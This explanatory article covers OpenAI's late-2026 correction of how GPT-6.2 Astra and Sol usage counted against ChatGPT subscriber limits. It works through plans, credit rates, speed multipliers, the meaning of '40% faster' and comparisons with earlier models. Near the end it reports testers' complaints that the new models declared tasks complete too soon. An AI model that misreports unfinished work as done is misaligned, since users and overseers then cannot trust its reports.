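# OpenAI's November 2026 correction to how GPT-6.2 usage counts against subscriber limits

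## How ChatGPT plans count and limit the use of GPT-6.2

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026, and for about a week it counted too little of their use against ChatGPT subscribers' limits. On 25 November it announced that, after a correction, subscribers would reach their limits 40% faster on Astra and 25% faster on Sol than the week before, and that those on the Go, Plus, Pro and Business plans would get a one-time usage reset, according to The News International's *OpenAI offers one-time usage reset after GPT-6.2 billing error* (2026).

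ChatGPT has three parts. Chat is ordinary conversation. Work is an agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps, and people use it for research, documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Codex is an agent for software development. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Work and Codex* recommends Astra for complex coding and professional work, such as tracing a bug across several services or turning source documents into a slide deck. It describes Sol more generally, as a model that works with text, images and tools. Astra is more capable than Sol and uses up a plan's allowance faster.

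Astra runs only in Work and Codex. Sol started there too, and *OpenAI Admits GPT-6.2 Billing Error* (Faisal, 2026) reported that on 23 November Sol also began to power Chat for Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers. OpenAI is still rolling out the Enterprise Chat version as a preview to eligible workspaces.

### The plans and their limits

Each subscription includes an allowance, which is the amount of use it covers in a fixed period. Work and Codex share this allowance, so an afternoon of coding leaves less for making a slide deck. The table gives monthly US prices and the limits on Work and Codex. The Go and Plus prices come from a May 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Codex Pricing*, the Pro prices from OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, and the Business prices from the plan's page on OpenAI's website. A "seat" is one member's place in a company's workspace.

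| Plan | Price per month | Limits in Work and Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Go | $8 | Monthly |
| Plus | $20 | Five-hour and weekly |
| Pro 100 | $100 | Weekly |
| Pro 200 | $200 | Weekly |
| Pro 500 | $500 | Weekly |
| Business Standard seat | $25, or $20 with annual billing | Five-hour and weekly |
| Business Premium seat | $125, or $100 with annual billing | Weekly |
| Enterprise | By contract | Depends on the contract |

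On plans with both a five-hour and a weekly limit, a subscriber can keep working only while both have allowance left. According to OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, a five-hour window opens with the first message in Work or Codex after the previous window has ended. A subscriber who works intensively can use up the five-hour allowance in one hour and then has to wait, even if most of the weekly allowance is left. Someone who works steadily may never reach the five-hour limit but still use up the weekly allowance before the week ends. The three Pro plans currently have no five-hour limit, so a Pro subscriber can use the whole week's allowance in a day.

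When a subscriber reaches a limit, Codex can finish the turn it is working on, subject to fair-use limits, according to OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*. The subscriber then waits for the limit to reset, uses a saved reset if there is one, or pays for more usage.

Many Enterprise customers have what OpenAI calls flexible pricing, which means they pay for use in credits (a unit explained below) and have no fixed limits. As of May, those without it had the same limits per seat as Plus for most features. Other Enterprise customers have contracts under which OpenAI bills Codex by the token in US dollars.

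OpenAI gives no fixed number of messages or tasks that an allowance covers, and it shows subscribers only a percentage. It publishes wide estimates for some models. On GPT-6 Astra, a Plus subscriber could expect between 5 and 45 local messages (requests that run on the user's own computer) in a five-hour window, a range of little use for planning a day's work. There is even less information about the weekly limit. Morph's *codex pricing*, a software vendor's guide, notes that OpenAI mentions weekly limits without giving numbers.

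The Pro plans include more usage than Plus. OpenAI recently doubled the Work and Codex allowance on Pro 100 and Pro 500. Pro 200 subscribers had been on two different allowances, and OpenAI raised the lower one to match the higher. It did not change the Plus allowance. The company warned Pro subscribers that a larger allowance "does not guarantee twice as many completed tasks", because the amount each task uses depends on how it runs.

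### From a request to a deduction

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. OpenAI measures use of Work and Codex in tokens, with different rates for fresh input, cached input and output.

Suppose a programmer asks Codex to fix a failing test. Codex sends the model the request, along with its own instructions and any files it has opened. These tokens are fresh input because the model is processing them for the first time. The model then generates output tokens, perhaps some reasoning followed by a command to run the test. Codex runs the command, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again.

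The model needs the whole conversation for this new call, but it has just processed most of it. OpenAI keeps that processed text in a cache and charges for it at a much lower rate, as cached input. Only the new material, here the test result, counts as fresh input. An agent may repeat this loop dozens of times, and the conversation grows each time, so in a long task cached input tokens can far outnumber the others. OpenAI does not charge Codex users extra for storing text in the cache.

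OpenAI then weights each class of token by the model that handled it and multiplies the total by a factor for the speed mode. For use that customers pay for in credits, OpenAI publishes the weights in a table called the rate card. The formula for Work and Codex at Standard speed is:

Credits = (fresh input tokens ÷ 1,000,000 × input rate) + (cached input tokens ÷ 1,000,000 × cached rate) + (output tokens ÷ 1,000,000 × output rate)

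The rates for GPT-6.2, in credits per million tokens, are these:

| Model | Fresh input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 200 | 10 | 1,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 50 | 2.5 | 250 |

Astra costs four times as much as Sol in every column. On both models, an output token costs five times as much as a fresh input token, and a cached token costs a twentieth as much.

For example, a task with 40,000 tokens of fresh input, 400,000 of cached input and 10,000 of output uses 22 credits on Astra: 8 for the fresh input (40,000 ÷ 1,000,000 × 200), 4 for the cached input and 10 for the output. On Sol, the same tokens use 2, 1 and 2.5 credits, for a total of 5.5, which is within the 2 to 15 credits that OpenAI gives for a typical Codex task on that model.

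In this example, output makes up about 2% of the tokens but 45% of the charge, while cached input makes up almost nine tenths of the tokens but less than a fifth of the charge. The Astra charge would have been 98 credits if none of the 440,000 input tokens had come from the cache. The charge for a task therefore depends heavily on how much of the conversation is cached and how much the model writes, and subscribers can't see either amount when they type a request.

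The same instruction can use more allowance or credits for one person than for another. A higher reasoning level usually makes the model write more tokens, though each token counts the same. The Ultra setting can also start additional agents, whose tokens count too. Failed tasks still use allowance or credits. OpenAI does not count the automatic safety checks in which a separate reviewer approves or blocks an agent's actions.

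The four-to-one ratio between Astra and Sol applies per token. If Astra finishes a job with half as many tokens of each class as Sol, the job still counts as twice as much usage.

### Allowance and credits

The rate card governs credits, which most subscribers do not use first. On Plus and Pro, OpenAI deducts usage from the included allowance first and from credits only when the allowance has run out, according to its *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)*. Credits last 12 months from purchase. OpenAI currently sells them to only a limited group of Go subscribers, so most people on Go who reach their limit cannot buy credits to continue.

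Business works in a similar way, with a pool of credits that the whole workspace shares. A standard ChatGPT seat uses its included allowance before it draws on the pool. Some workspaces also have Codex-only seats, which have no allowance and use credits from the first request. Enterprise workspaces with flexible pricing also pay in credits.

The arithmetic above gives the charge for anyone who pays in credits, but it can't show how much of a plan's allowance a task uses, because OpenAI has not published the size of any allowance in tokens or credits. On its Pro page, the company illustrates how changing plans affects the weekly limit with a made-up allowance of 60 units, and adds that the numbers are not real quotas. If a weekly allowance were worth 2,200 credits, the example task on Astra would use 1% of it, but subscribers can't replace that hypothetical figure with a published one.

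OpenAI may not weight use included in a plan the same way as use paid for with purchased credits. An earlier promotion on GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, applied only to use bought with credits, and OpenAI left included use and the five-hour and weekly limits unchanged.

The November correction did not change the credit rates for GPT-6.2. OpenAI's online rate card listed the same six figures on 21 November, four days before the announcement, as on 1 December. The launch-week error was in how usage was deducted from allowances, for which there is no public rate card.

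### Fast and Ultrafast

The speed modes give the clearest evidence that OpenAI keeps two sets of weights. Fast and Ultrafast return answers sooner but normally use more allowance or credits for the same tokens. The multipliers below are relative to Standard speed on the same model.

| Mode | Against the allowance | Against purchased credits |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2.5× | 2× |
| Ultrafast on GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 6× | 3× until 28 February 2027, then 6× |
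| Ultrafast on GPT-6 Astra | 8× | 6× |

On GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast uses a Pro 500 subscriber's allowance at eight times the Standard rate. After the allowance runs out, Ultrafast costs six times the Standard rate in credits. The two multipliers would be equal if the allowance and credits used the same scale. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI lowered the allowance multiplier to six and, as a promotion, the credit multiplier to three. The allowance multiplier is now twice the credit multiplier, a wider proportional gap than on Astra. The gap will close on 1 March 2027, when the credit multiplier rises to six.

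In the worked example, Fast mode doubles the credit charge to 44 on Astra and 11 on Sol. The Ultrafast charge is currently 66 credits on Astra and 16.5 on Sol, and will be 132 and 33 from March. Sol at Ultrafast speed will then use more credits than Astra at Standard speed, which uses 22 for the same tokens.

Few subscribers can choose Ultrafast. Pro 500 includes it for both GPT-6.2 models, while Pro 200 includes it only for Sol in Codex. Eligible Enterprise and Edu workspaces (Edu is the plan for universities and schools) can also use it and pay with their workspace credits. Subscribers to Plus, Pro 100 and Business can't use it, even if they buy credits.

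Until 31 December 2026, OpenAI counts Fast mode at the Standard rate for Business Standard and Premium seats, whether the use comes out of the allowance or out of workspace credits. If the usual rate returns unchanged in January, the same work in Fast mode will use two and a half times as much of the allowance.

### Flat charges in Chat

When a Business or Enterprise workspace pays for Chat in credits, OpenAI charges a flat amount per message, regardless of length. A message to GPT-6.2 Sol costs about 10 credits at all three available reasoning levels (Medium, High and Extra High), whereas in Codex a higher reasoning level would normally cost more.

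Chat's flat charge of 10 credits is high for a short question. At Sol's rates in Codex, a message with 2,000 tokens of fresh input and a 500-token answer would use less than a quarter of a credit. The flat charge is lower than the Codex rate only for very long exchanges, since 10 credits would cover 40,000 tokens of output from Sol in Codex. Chat's fastest setting, Instant, uses no credits and has no fixed limit, though OpenAI restricts abusive use.

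Some Enterprise customers are exceptions. Under Enterprise contracts billed in dollars, OpenAI charges by the token for the whole product, including Chat messages. A small group of Enterprise customers still has an older Codex rate card that works more like Chat, where a message averages about 9 credits on Astra and 4 on Sol.

These flat charges affect individual subscribers less directly. Chat has its own message limits, separate from the Work and Codex allowance, and the credits that Plus and Pro subscribers buy go mainly towards Work, Codex and ChatGPT's tools for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Business seats also count messages to the Pro models in Chat separately from Codex use. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* lists 15 of these messages a month for a Standard seat and 50 a week for a Premium seat. OpenAI has announced a shared limit across ChatGPT and Codex for Business from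 December.

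## What OpenAI miscounted and what the correction changed

In the week after GPT-6.2 launched, using it ran down subscribers' allowances too slowly. Most news reports called this undercount a billing error, which is slightly misleading because subscribers pay a fixed price. About a week after the launch, OpenAI switched to a higher, corrected rate and told subscribers in an email that contained no figures. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads ChatGPT and Codex at the company, gave the percentages on X a day later.

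### The announcements

| Event | UTC | Pacific time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces Astra and Sol on X | 17 November, 18:02 | 17 November, 10:02 |
| First email reaches subscribers | 25 November, about 03:00 | 24 November, about 19:00 |
| Sottiaux posts the percentages on X | 26 November, 02:50 | 25 November, 18:50 |

The times of the two posts come from their ID numbers, which encode when each was posted on X. The time of the email comes from *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box* (Gupta, 2026). OpenAI sent subscribers a second email after Sottiaux's post.

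Sottiaux posted on a Wednesday evening in California, when it was already Thursday in Europe and Asia. Faisal dated the post "Wednesday, November 26", which combines the weekday in California with the date in Asia. The email's date also depends on the time zone, since it went out on Tuesday the 24th in OpenAI's local time and Wednesday the 25th in UTC.

OpenAI's rate card is consistent with Faisal's date of 23 November for Sol's arrival in Chat. On 21 November OpenAI still restricted Sol to Work and Codex, and by 1 December it had added a price for Sol in Chat.

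OpenAI has not explained what caused the error or given the exact time of the fix. Gupta understood from the email that the company had already corrected the count. If so, the launch-week rate applied for at most seven days and nine hours.

### Which use OpenAI undercounted

The first email had the subject line "An update to Codex usage" and was four sentences long. OpenAI wrote that some requests to Astra and Sol in Codex had "used less of your allowance than intended, including in Ultrafast mode". It told subscribers that they "may notice" reaching their limits sooner, and that their subscription price was not changing. Gupta, writing before Sottiaux's post, pointed out that OpenAI did not say in the email how large the undercount was, when it began, which plans it affected, or whether OpenAI would later charge for the missing usage.

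Sottiaux wrote that the undercount dated from the launch and that OpenAI would not charge anyone for past use. He put the change at 40% for Astra and 25% for Sol, added that GPT-6.2 still allows more work than earlier models, and offered subscribers a free reset. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI承认GPT-6.2计费出错* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying the technology site The Decoder, the mistaken discount went to most users and other models were unaffected. 杨 (2026) gave the same account in *OpenAI 计费出错，Astra 消耗速度加快 40%、Sol 加快 25%*. These reports all go back to Sottiaux's post, so their agreement helps establish what he wrote but does not independently confirm his figures.

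The email mentioned "some" requests, while the reports of the post mention "most users". Both can be true, because most users could each have made a few requests that OpenAI undercounted. But they could give a subscriber different impressions of the effect. If OpenAI undercounted only some requests, the effect depends on how many of those a person made.

Ultrafast mode cannot explain much of the error because most users have no access to it. The email also listed Ultrafast as part of the error, which implies that requests at other speeds were undercounted too.

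The email mentioned only Codex. Faisal reported that the faster deductions also apply in Work, which is plausible because Work and Codex share an allowance. Ordinary conversations in Chat, however, had separate message limits at the time, and Sol had been available there for less than two days when the email went out. OpenAI told casual Chat users to expect little difference.

Customers who pay for everything in credits, such as Enterprise workspaces with flexible pricing, had no allowance for OpenAI to undercount.

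OpenAI's decision not to deduct past uncounted usage mattered most to subscribers who were partway through a week when the fix came. For example, a subscriber who works only on Astra, at a steady pace, might have used half of the weekly allowance in two and a half days. After the fix, the remaining half would last 1.8 days. If OpenAI had also deducted the usage it missed, the subscriber would have lost another 20 percentage points, and the remaining 30% would have lasted little more than one day.

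### The price of credits

The correction did not change the published credit rates for GPT-6.2. OpenAI's rate card of 21 November, from the middle of launch week, when the company was still undercounting usage, lists the same rates as the card of 1 December, from after the fix.

The surcharges for Ultrafast did not change either, and OpenAI kept its estimate for a typical Codex task on Sol. OpenAI made other changes between the two dates, none of which raised a price. It added Sol to Chat, suspended the Fast mode surcharge on Business seats, and lowered the rates for GPT-6 Rosalind Research, a specialised model for approved organisations, by a third until at least the end of the year.

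The card covers Business, Enterprise and Edu, so the comparison doesn't include credit rates for Plus and Pro, which OpenAI lists on a separate page. The two copies are ten days apart, so the comparison would also miss a change that OpenAI made and reversed in between, though nothing in the email or in the accounts of Sottiaux's post suggests one.

OpenAI got the allowance wrong but its credit prices stayed the same, possibly because it uses separate weights for included use and for credits, as the speed modes suggest. OpenAI's February 2026 post *beyond rate limits* describes a single system that tracks limits, usage and credit balances together, but that system could still use two sets of weights.

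The correction can still cost money to people who buy credits, because their allowance now runs out earlier. The example task from the previous section used 22 credits on Astra, or 1% of a hypothetical weekly allowance worth 2,200 credits. At the launch-week rate, the task would have used 0.71%, so the allowance would have covered 140 such tasks a week instead of 100. A subscriber who still wants to run 140 has to buy 880 credits a week for the other 40, at an unchanged price per credit.

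### What "40% faster" means

The 40% figure most naturally describes how much faster the allowance drains, which means each task deducts 1.4 times as much as before. The same allowance then covers 1 ÷ 1.4, or 71%, of the earlier work, so a subscriber who uses only Astra gets 29% less done. On Sol, the multiplier is 1.25, so the allowance covers 80% of the earlier work, or 20% less.

The percentages differ because they use different baselines. Subscribers got 40% more work from Astra at the launch-week rate than at the corrected rate, which means the corrected rate gives them 29% less than the launch-week rate did. The accidental discount during launch week was 29% on Astra and 20% on Sol.

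"40% faster" could also mean that subscribers reach the limit in 40% less time. The allowance would then cover 60% as much work as before, so each task would deduct about 1.67 times as much (1 ÷ 0.6). The table compares the two readings for someone who works at a steady pace.

| | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| **Allowance drains 40% or 25% faster** | | |
| Deduction per task, against launch week | 1.4× | 1.25× |
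| Work that the same allowance covers | 71% | 80% |
| An allowance that lasted five days now lasts | 3.6 days | 4 days |
| **Time to the limit falls by 40% or 25%** | | |
| Deduction per task, against launch week | 1.67× | 1.33× |
| Work that the same allowance covers | 60% | 75% |
| An allowance that lasted five days now lasts | 3 days | 3.75 days |

Sottiaux's wording supports the reading about speed. *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over* (Barlow, 2026) quotes him as saying that "the same work will use more of your plan's usage allowance". This describes a larger deduction per task, so the simplest reading of the 40% is the size of that increase. Barlow also warned that reaching a limit 40% faster is not the same as a 40% cut in the limit, as The News International reported.

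Some coverage confuses a faster rate of use with an equal cut in the limits. Loupia (2026), in the summary of *OpenAI corrige une erreur et réduit votre quota Codex avec GPT-6.2*, wrote that the quota would run out 40% faster on Astra, but the article's web address has the limits falling by 40. A quota that runs out 40% faster is effectively about 29% smaller, so a reader who relied on the address would overestimate the loss on Astra by 11 percentage points.

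Several outlets also wrote "up to" 40%. This is fair in a headline about both models, since 40% is the higher of the two figures. Erard (2026), in *Ojo con GPT-6.2*, applied "up to" to each model's figure, making both figures maximums, while other accounts of the post give them as estimates. If Erard's version were right, 29% and 20% would be the largest losses a subscriber could see, and many would lose less.

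On plans with a five-hour limit, an allowance that was just enough for five hours on Astra in the launch week now runs out after about three hours and 34 minutes. The subscriber then waits almost an hour and a half for the next window. On Sol, the same allowance lasts four hours.

### People who use several models

Few subscribers use one model for everything. For mixed use, the new deduction as a multiple of the old one is:

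Multiplier = 1 + 0.4a + 0.25s

Here *a* is Astra's share of what OpenAI deducted from the allowance in the launch week, and *s* is Sol's share. The rest came from other models, whose rates did not change. If Astra made up half of the deductions and Sol 30%, the multiplier is 1 + 0.2 + 0.075, or 1.275. The allowance then covers 78% of the work it covered before, and lasts 3.9 days instead of five.

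The shares in the formula are shares of deductions, not shares of tasks or hours. Suppose someone ran the same number of tasks on Astra and Sol, with the same number of tokens in each task. If the corrected allowance weights the models four to one, as the credit rates do, Astra accounted for 78% of that person's launch-week deductions and Sol for 22%. The multiplier is then 1.37, close to that of someone who used only Astra.

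The correction also raised Astra's deductions more than Sol's, so Astra's rate rose 12% relative to Sol's (1.4 ÷ 1.25 = 1.12). If the proper ratio is four to one, OpenAI had been deducting Astra usage at about 3.6 times the Sol rate during the launch week.

This gives people a reason to move some work to Sol. Gupta described a British subscriber who used a donation to buy a £500 Pro plan to run Astra at high reasoning levels. The email arrived four days before the subscriber's weekly reset, and they now expected to get much less use out of the plan, probably mostly on Sol. If their remaining allowance would have just covered those four days on Astra, it would now cover 2.9 days.

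Such a subscriber could make up for the whole correction by moving 38% of their tasks to Sol, provided that Sol can do them with a similar number of tokens. This again assumes that a task on Sol deducts a quarter as much. If *x* is the share of tasks that goes to Sol, fitting the old number of tasks into the same allowance requires (1 − x) + x ÷ 4 = 1 ÷ 1.4, which gives x = 0.38. The saving will be smaller for tasks that Sol does badly or has to repeat.

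### Why the average may not fit

OpenAI has not explained how it calculated the two percentages, each of which is a single figure for a large and varied group of people. They could be ratios between two sets of weights, in which case every affected request would show the same increase. They could also be averages across all use of each model, and individual results could then be much higher or lower.

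The word "some" in the email makes it more likely that the headline figures are averages, which would mean the affected requests were undercounted by more than those figures. If 40% is the average, OpenAI deducted only about 71 points of allowance for every 100 it should have deducted for Astra use in the launch week. The missing 29 points must all have come from the affected requests, so these made up at least 29% of Astra use, even if OpenAI deducted nothing for them.

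In a less extreme case, where half of the use was affected, OpenAI would have deducted about 21 points for requests that should have used 50. Instead of a 40% increase, a subscriber who made only affected requests would now see deductions rise to 2.3 times their launch-week level, and one who made none would see no change.

The correction's effect may also depend on the kind of work. Without knowing the cause, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which tasks were undercounted, but a hypothetical cause shows how much the effect could differ between two people. Suppose OpenAI had left cached input out of the count. The example task, with 400,000 cached tokens, would have counted as 18 credits' worth of usage instead of 22, so the fix would raise its deduction by 22%. A long task with ten times as much cached input and the same amount of everything else would go from 18 credits to 58, more than three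 times as much.

Comparing usage with "last week" can also mislead. A subscriber who ran small tests on launch day and started a large project on 25 November would have reached the limit sooner even if OpenAI had changed nothing. Someone who first tried GPT-6.2 after the fix has no launch-week use to compare with.

A second change made the comparison even harder. By 1 December OpenAI had merged the separate ChatGPT and Codex limits into one shared allowance on Plus, Pro and Business, according to TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’*. The title comes from a subscriber who complained on Reddit of losing a quarter of a five-hour allowance in seven minutes. At that pace the whole allowance would last 28 minutes. Even if all of the work was on Astra, it would have lasted only 39 minutes at the launch-week rate, so the correction explains little of why the allowance would run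 out so far short of five hours.

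## Whether GPT-6.2 still allows more work than the models before it

According to 杨, OpenAI's Sottiaux said that even at the corrected rate, an allowance goes further on GPT-6.2 Astra than on GPT-6 Astra, and further on GPT-6.2 Sol than on GPT-6.1 Sol. The accounts of his post give no figure for either gain, so both could be small. The correction raised deductions by a factor of 1.4 on Astra and 1.25 on Sol, so the claim can be true only if subscribers in launch week got more than 1.4 times as much work from GPT-6.2 Astra as from GPT-6 Astra, and more than 1.25 times as much from GPT-6.2 Sol as from GPT-6.1 Sol.

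The same allowance covers more work if OpenAI deducts less per token, if the model uses fewer tokens per task, or both. The two effects multiply. If OpenAI deducts 20% less per token and the model uses 10% fewer tokens, each task uses 72% as much of the allowance as before (0.8 × 0.9), so the allowance covers 39% more tasks.

At launch, OpenAI stressed the second effect. It promised in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that people could do more within their limits because the models would get better results on demanding tasks "with fewer output tokens". The promise didn't cover input tokens, which also count toward the limits. An agent that writes less in each step but takes more steps rereads the conversation more often, which increases its cached input.

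### The charge per token

The first effect is easy to test for credits because OpenAI lists all four models on the same rate card. The last column shows how many credits each model would use on the example task that takes 22 credits on GPT-6.2 Astra, assuming that every model uses the same tokens.

| Model | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | Example task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 250 | 25 | 1,250 | 32.5 credits |
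| GPT-6.2 Astra | 200 | 10 | 1,000 | 22 credits |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50 | 2.5 | 250 | 5.5 credits |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 50 | 2.5 | 250 | 5.5 credits |

On Astra, the example task now costs 32% fewer credits, so the same number of credits covers 48% more of these tasks. The size of the gain depends on cached input, for which OpenAI cut the rate by 60%, against 20% for the other two classes. If *c* is the share of the GPT-6 Astra charge that came from cached input, then with unchanged token counts:

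New charge ÷ old charge = 0.8 − 0.4c

The saving is smallest, at 20%, for a task with no cached input, so the same credits cover 25% more work. In the example, *c* is 31%. If the example had ten times as much cached input and everything else stayed the same, the charge would fall from 122.5 credits to 58, and the same credits would cover more than twice as much work.

If OpenAI weights the allowance in the same proportions as credits, the claim about Astra holds even if GPT-6.2 Astra uses no fewer tokens than GPT-6 Astra. It could use up to 25% more tokens of every class, and an allowance would still cover at least as much work. On the same assumption, an allowance used on GPT-6.2 Astra covered about 2.1 times as many of the example tasks in launch week as it would have on GPT-6 Astra, and it covers about 1.5 times as many after the correction.

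GPT-6.2 Sol has the same rates as GPT-6.1 Sol, so on the credit scale it can allow more work only if it uses fewer tokens.

The weak point in this test is the assumption, since the speed modes suggest that OpenAI weights allowances differently from credits.

### Messages per five hours

OpenAI's estimates of how many local messages fit into a five-hour window on Plus describe the allowance itself. Morph copied the figures for the older models in October, before GPT-6.2 existed. The last column below shows what OpenAI's GPT-6.2 estimates would become if they reflected the launch-week rate and still needed correcting.

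| | Older model | GPT-6.2, OpenAI's estimate | GPT-6.2, if the estimate needs correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 5–45 | 6–50 | about 4–36 |
| Sol | 15–160 | 17–180 | about 14–144 |

Taken at face value, the estimates support Sottiaux. Subscribers would get 11% to 20% more messages with GPT-6.2 Astra than with GPT-6 Astra, and about 13% more with the new Sol than with the old one. But if OpenAI based the estimates on how it counted usage in launch week, the upper estimate for Astra must be divided by 1.4, giving 36 messages, and the one for Sol by 1.25, giving 144. Astra would then allow up to a fifth fewer messages than its predecessor, and Sol about a tenth fewer.

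The estimates therefore agree with the claim and count as evidence for it only if they show the corrected rate. OpenAI does not state which rate they show. Estimates made before the fix could still show the corrected rate if OpenAI based them on the weights it intended to apply rather than on what it was actually deducting.

Even on the favourable reading, the gain for Astra is smaller than the credit rates suggest. Those rates alone would give at least 25% more work for the same tokens, but if OpenAI rounded the upper figures to the nearest five, the largest gain they allow is 24% (52.5 ÷ 42.5). Either the allowance weights fell by less than the credit rates, or an average message to GPT-6.2 Astra uses more tokens than one to GPT-6 Astra. The second explanation is compatible with the launch claim, since the model might do more work per message.

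For GPT-6.2 Sol, 13% more messages means each one uses about 11% less of the allowance. Its credit rates match those of GPT-6.1 Sol. If its allowance weights do too, the saving must come from using fewer tokens per message, as OpenAI said at launch.

### The older averages per message

On the legacy rate card for some Enterprise customers, a message averages about 16 credits on GPT-6 Astra and 9 on GPT-6.2 Astra, so the same credits would cover 78% more messages on the newer model. The average is 4 credits on both GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol, so the same credits would cover no more messages on the new Sol. Rounding could hide a modest gain on Sol, because averages of 4.4 and 3.9 credits would both appear as 4.

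For Astra, the gain is 48% in the example task, 11% to 20% in the message estimates and 78% in the legacy averages. Cached input could explain much of the spread. If token counts were unchanged, the fall in the legacy average from 16 credits to 9 would mean that cached input had made up about 59% of the GPT-6 Astra charge, nearly double its share in the example. That is plausible for long coding sessions.

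An earlier change of model also suggests that cached input weighs heavily. Between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, OpenAI halved the rate for cached input and left the other two alone, and the legacy average went from 5 credits to 4. It did so even though GPT-6.1 Sol wrote roughly 10% to 30% more output tokens in the tests reported in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026). (Artificial Analysis is a company that runs its own tests of AI models.)

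Caching can't explain why the message estimates are so much lower than the other two figures, since even uncached work should gain 25%. The message estimates apply to the allowance, whereas the example and the legacy averages are in credits, and separate weights for the two would be enough to produce the difference. Messages are also a poor measure of work because a message can be a request to fix a typo or to build a new feature, and people may have given GPT-6.2 Astra different jobs from the ones they gave its predecessor.

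### Tests by outsiders

Independent tests avoid some of these problems because the tester chooses the tasks. They measure cost at the prices of OpenAI's API, which developers use to access the models and pay for by the token. The results also apply to credits, because Morph found that every credit rate equals the API price at 4 cents per credit, and the GPT-6.2 rates fit the same conversion. The main difference is that the API also charges for storing text in the cache.

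Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives launch-day results from an index of nine evaluations, which include office work, coding and scientific reasoning. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57, the same as GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) 지능, 성능 및 가격 분석*, its page on the older model, GPT-6 Astra cost $6.24 per task and generated 54 million output tokens over the index. GPT-6.2 Sol therefore cost about 94 cents per task, or 23 credits, compared with 156 credits for GPT-6 Astra.

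That is a large saving for anyone who can move from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Sol, but Sottiaux compared each model with its own predecessor. In September, Artificial Analysis reported a cost per task of $0.72 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $3.26 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.1 Sol therefore cost 22% as much as GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Sol costs 15% as much. GPT-6.2 Sol would be about a third cheaper per task than GPT-6.1 Sol, entirely because it uses fewer tokens, if both percentages came from the same test, but they come from different versions of the index. GPT-6 Astra's cost per task nearly doubled between the two versions while its token price stayed the same, so the tasks must have changed a good deal, and the new mix may suit Sol better.

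Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra. It also found that OpenAI's models occupy most of the frontier for output tokens per task, meaning rival models rarely match their scores with fewer tokens. A model can reach that frontier by scoring higher as well as by writing less, so the finding doesn't establish that GPT-6.2 Astra uses fewer tokens than its predecessor.

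OpenAI's benchmark results are more direct evidence. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI also reported a similar saving on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks. Lower prices can't explain the whole saving, because even if all of the cost had come from cached input, the price cut would have reduced it only to 40% of the earlier amount. If both models used the same mix of token types, GPT-6.2 Astra must have used at least 17% fewer tokens, and about half as many if that mix resembled the one in the example task. Subscribers can expect a saving of that size only on similar work and at the effort settings that OpenAI compared.

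In a small test described in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, Willison (2026) had each of the four models draw a pelican riding a bicycle at three levels of reasoning effort and gave the cost of each drawing in US cents.

| Effort | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18.37 | 11.55 | 3.66 | 2.41 |
| Extra high | 33.85 | 17.70 | 5.39 | 6.74 |
| Max | 63.21 | 88.71 | 13.48 | 13.69 |

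The new Astra was 37% cheaper than the old one at high effort and 48% cheaper at extra high, but 40% dearer at max. Since the prompt is short, nearly all of the cost is output. Allowing for the lower price, GPT-6.2 Astra wrote about 21% and 35% fewer tokens at the two lower settings and about 75% more at max. The new Sol was 34% cheaper at high effort, 25% dearer at extra high and about the same at max. (That 40% and 25% are also the figures for the correction is a coincidence.)

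These are single drawings, and a second attempt could easily have differed. The exercise also uses almost no cached input, where Astra's rates fell most. Still, the results give a reason to doubt that GPT-6.2 uses fewer tokens at every setting, and a subscriber who always picks the highest effort may see little of the saving.

### Tokens and finished work

A model can also save tokens by doing less. For a separate index of coding agents, Artificial Analysis ran the models in Codex at max effort. GPT-6.2 Astra scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol. Most of Sol's drop came from a test of questions about code, where its score fell by 14 points because it left out key facts more often. A shorter answer uses less of the allowance, but if a programmer has to ask again, the second answer may use up the tokens saved.

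GPT-6 Astra's token efficiency was also hard to improve on. When the model came out in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it used fewer tokens than any other agent in the coding index.

Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that early testers complained of unproductive loops and said the new models declared tasks complete too soon. OpenAI responded that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. Willison quotes one pre-release tester, Theo Browne, who asked the model for a new level for the game *Outer Wilds*. Two hours in, it stopped to ask him which of two obscure file names one of its own helper agents was using.

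A small drop in reliability could cancel the gain that OpenAI's message estimates imply for Sol. Suppose GPT-6.2 Sol uses 12% less of the allowance per attempt than GPT-6.1 Sol, but the share of attempts that succeed falls from 80% to 70%. The two models would then use almost exactly the same allowance per finished task.

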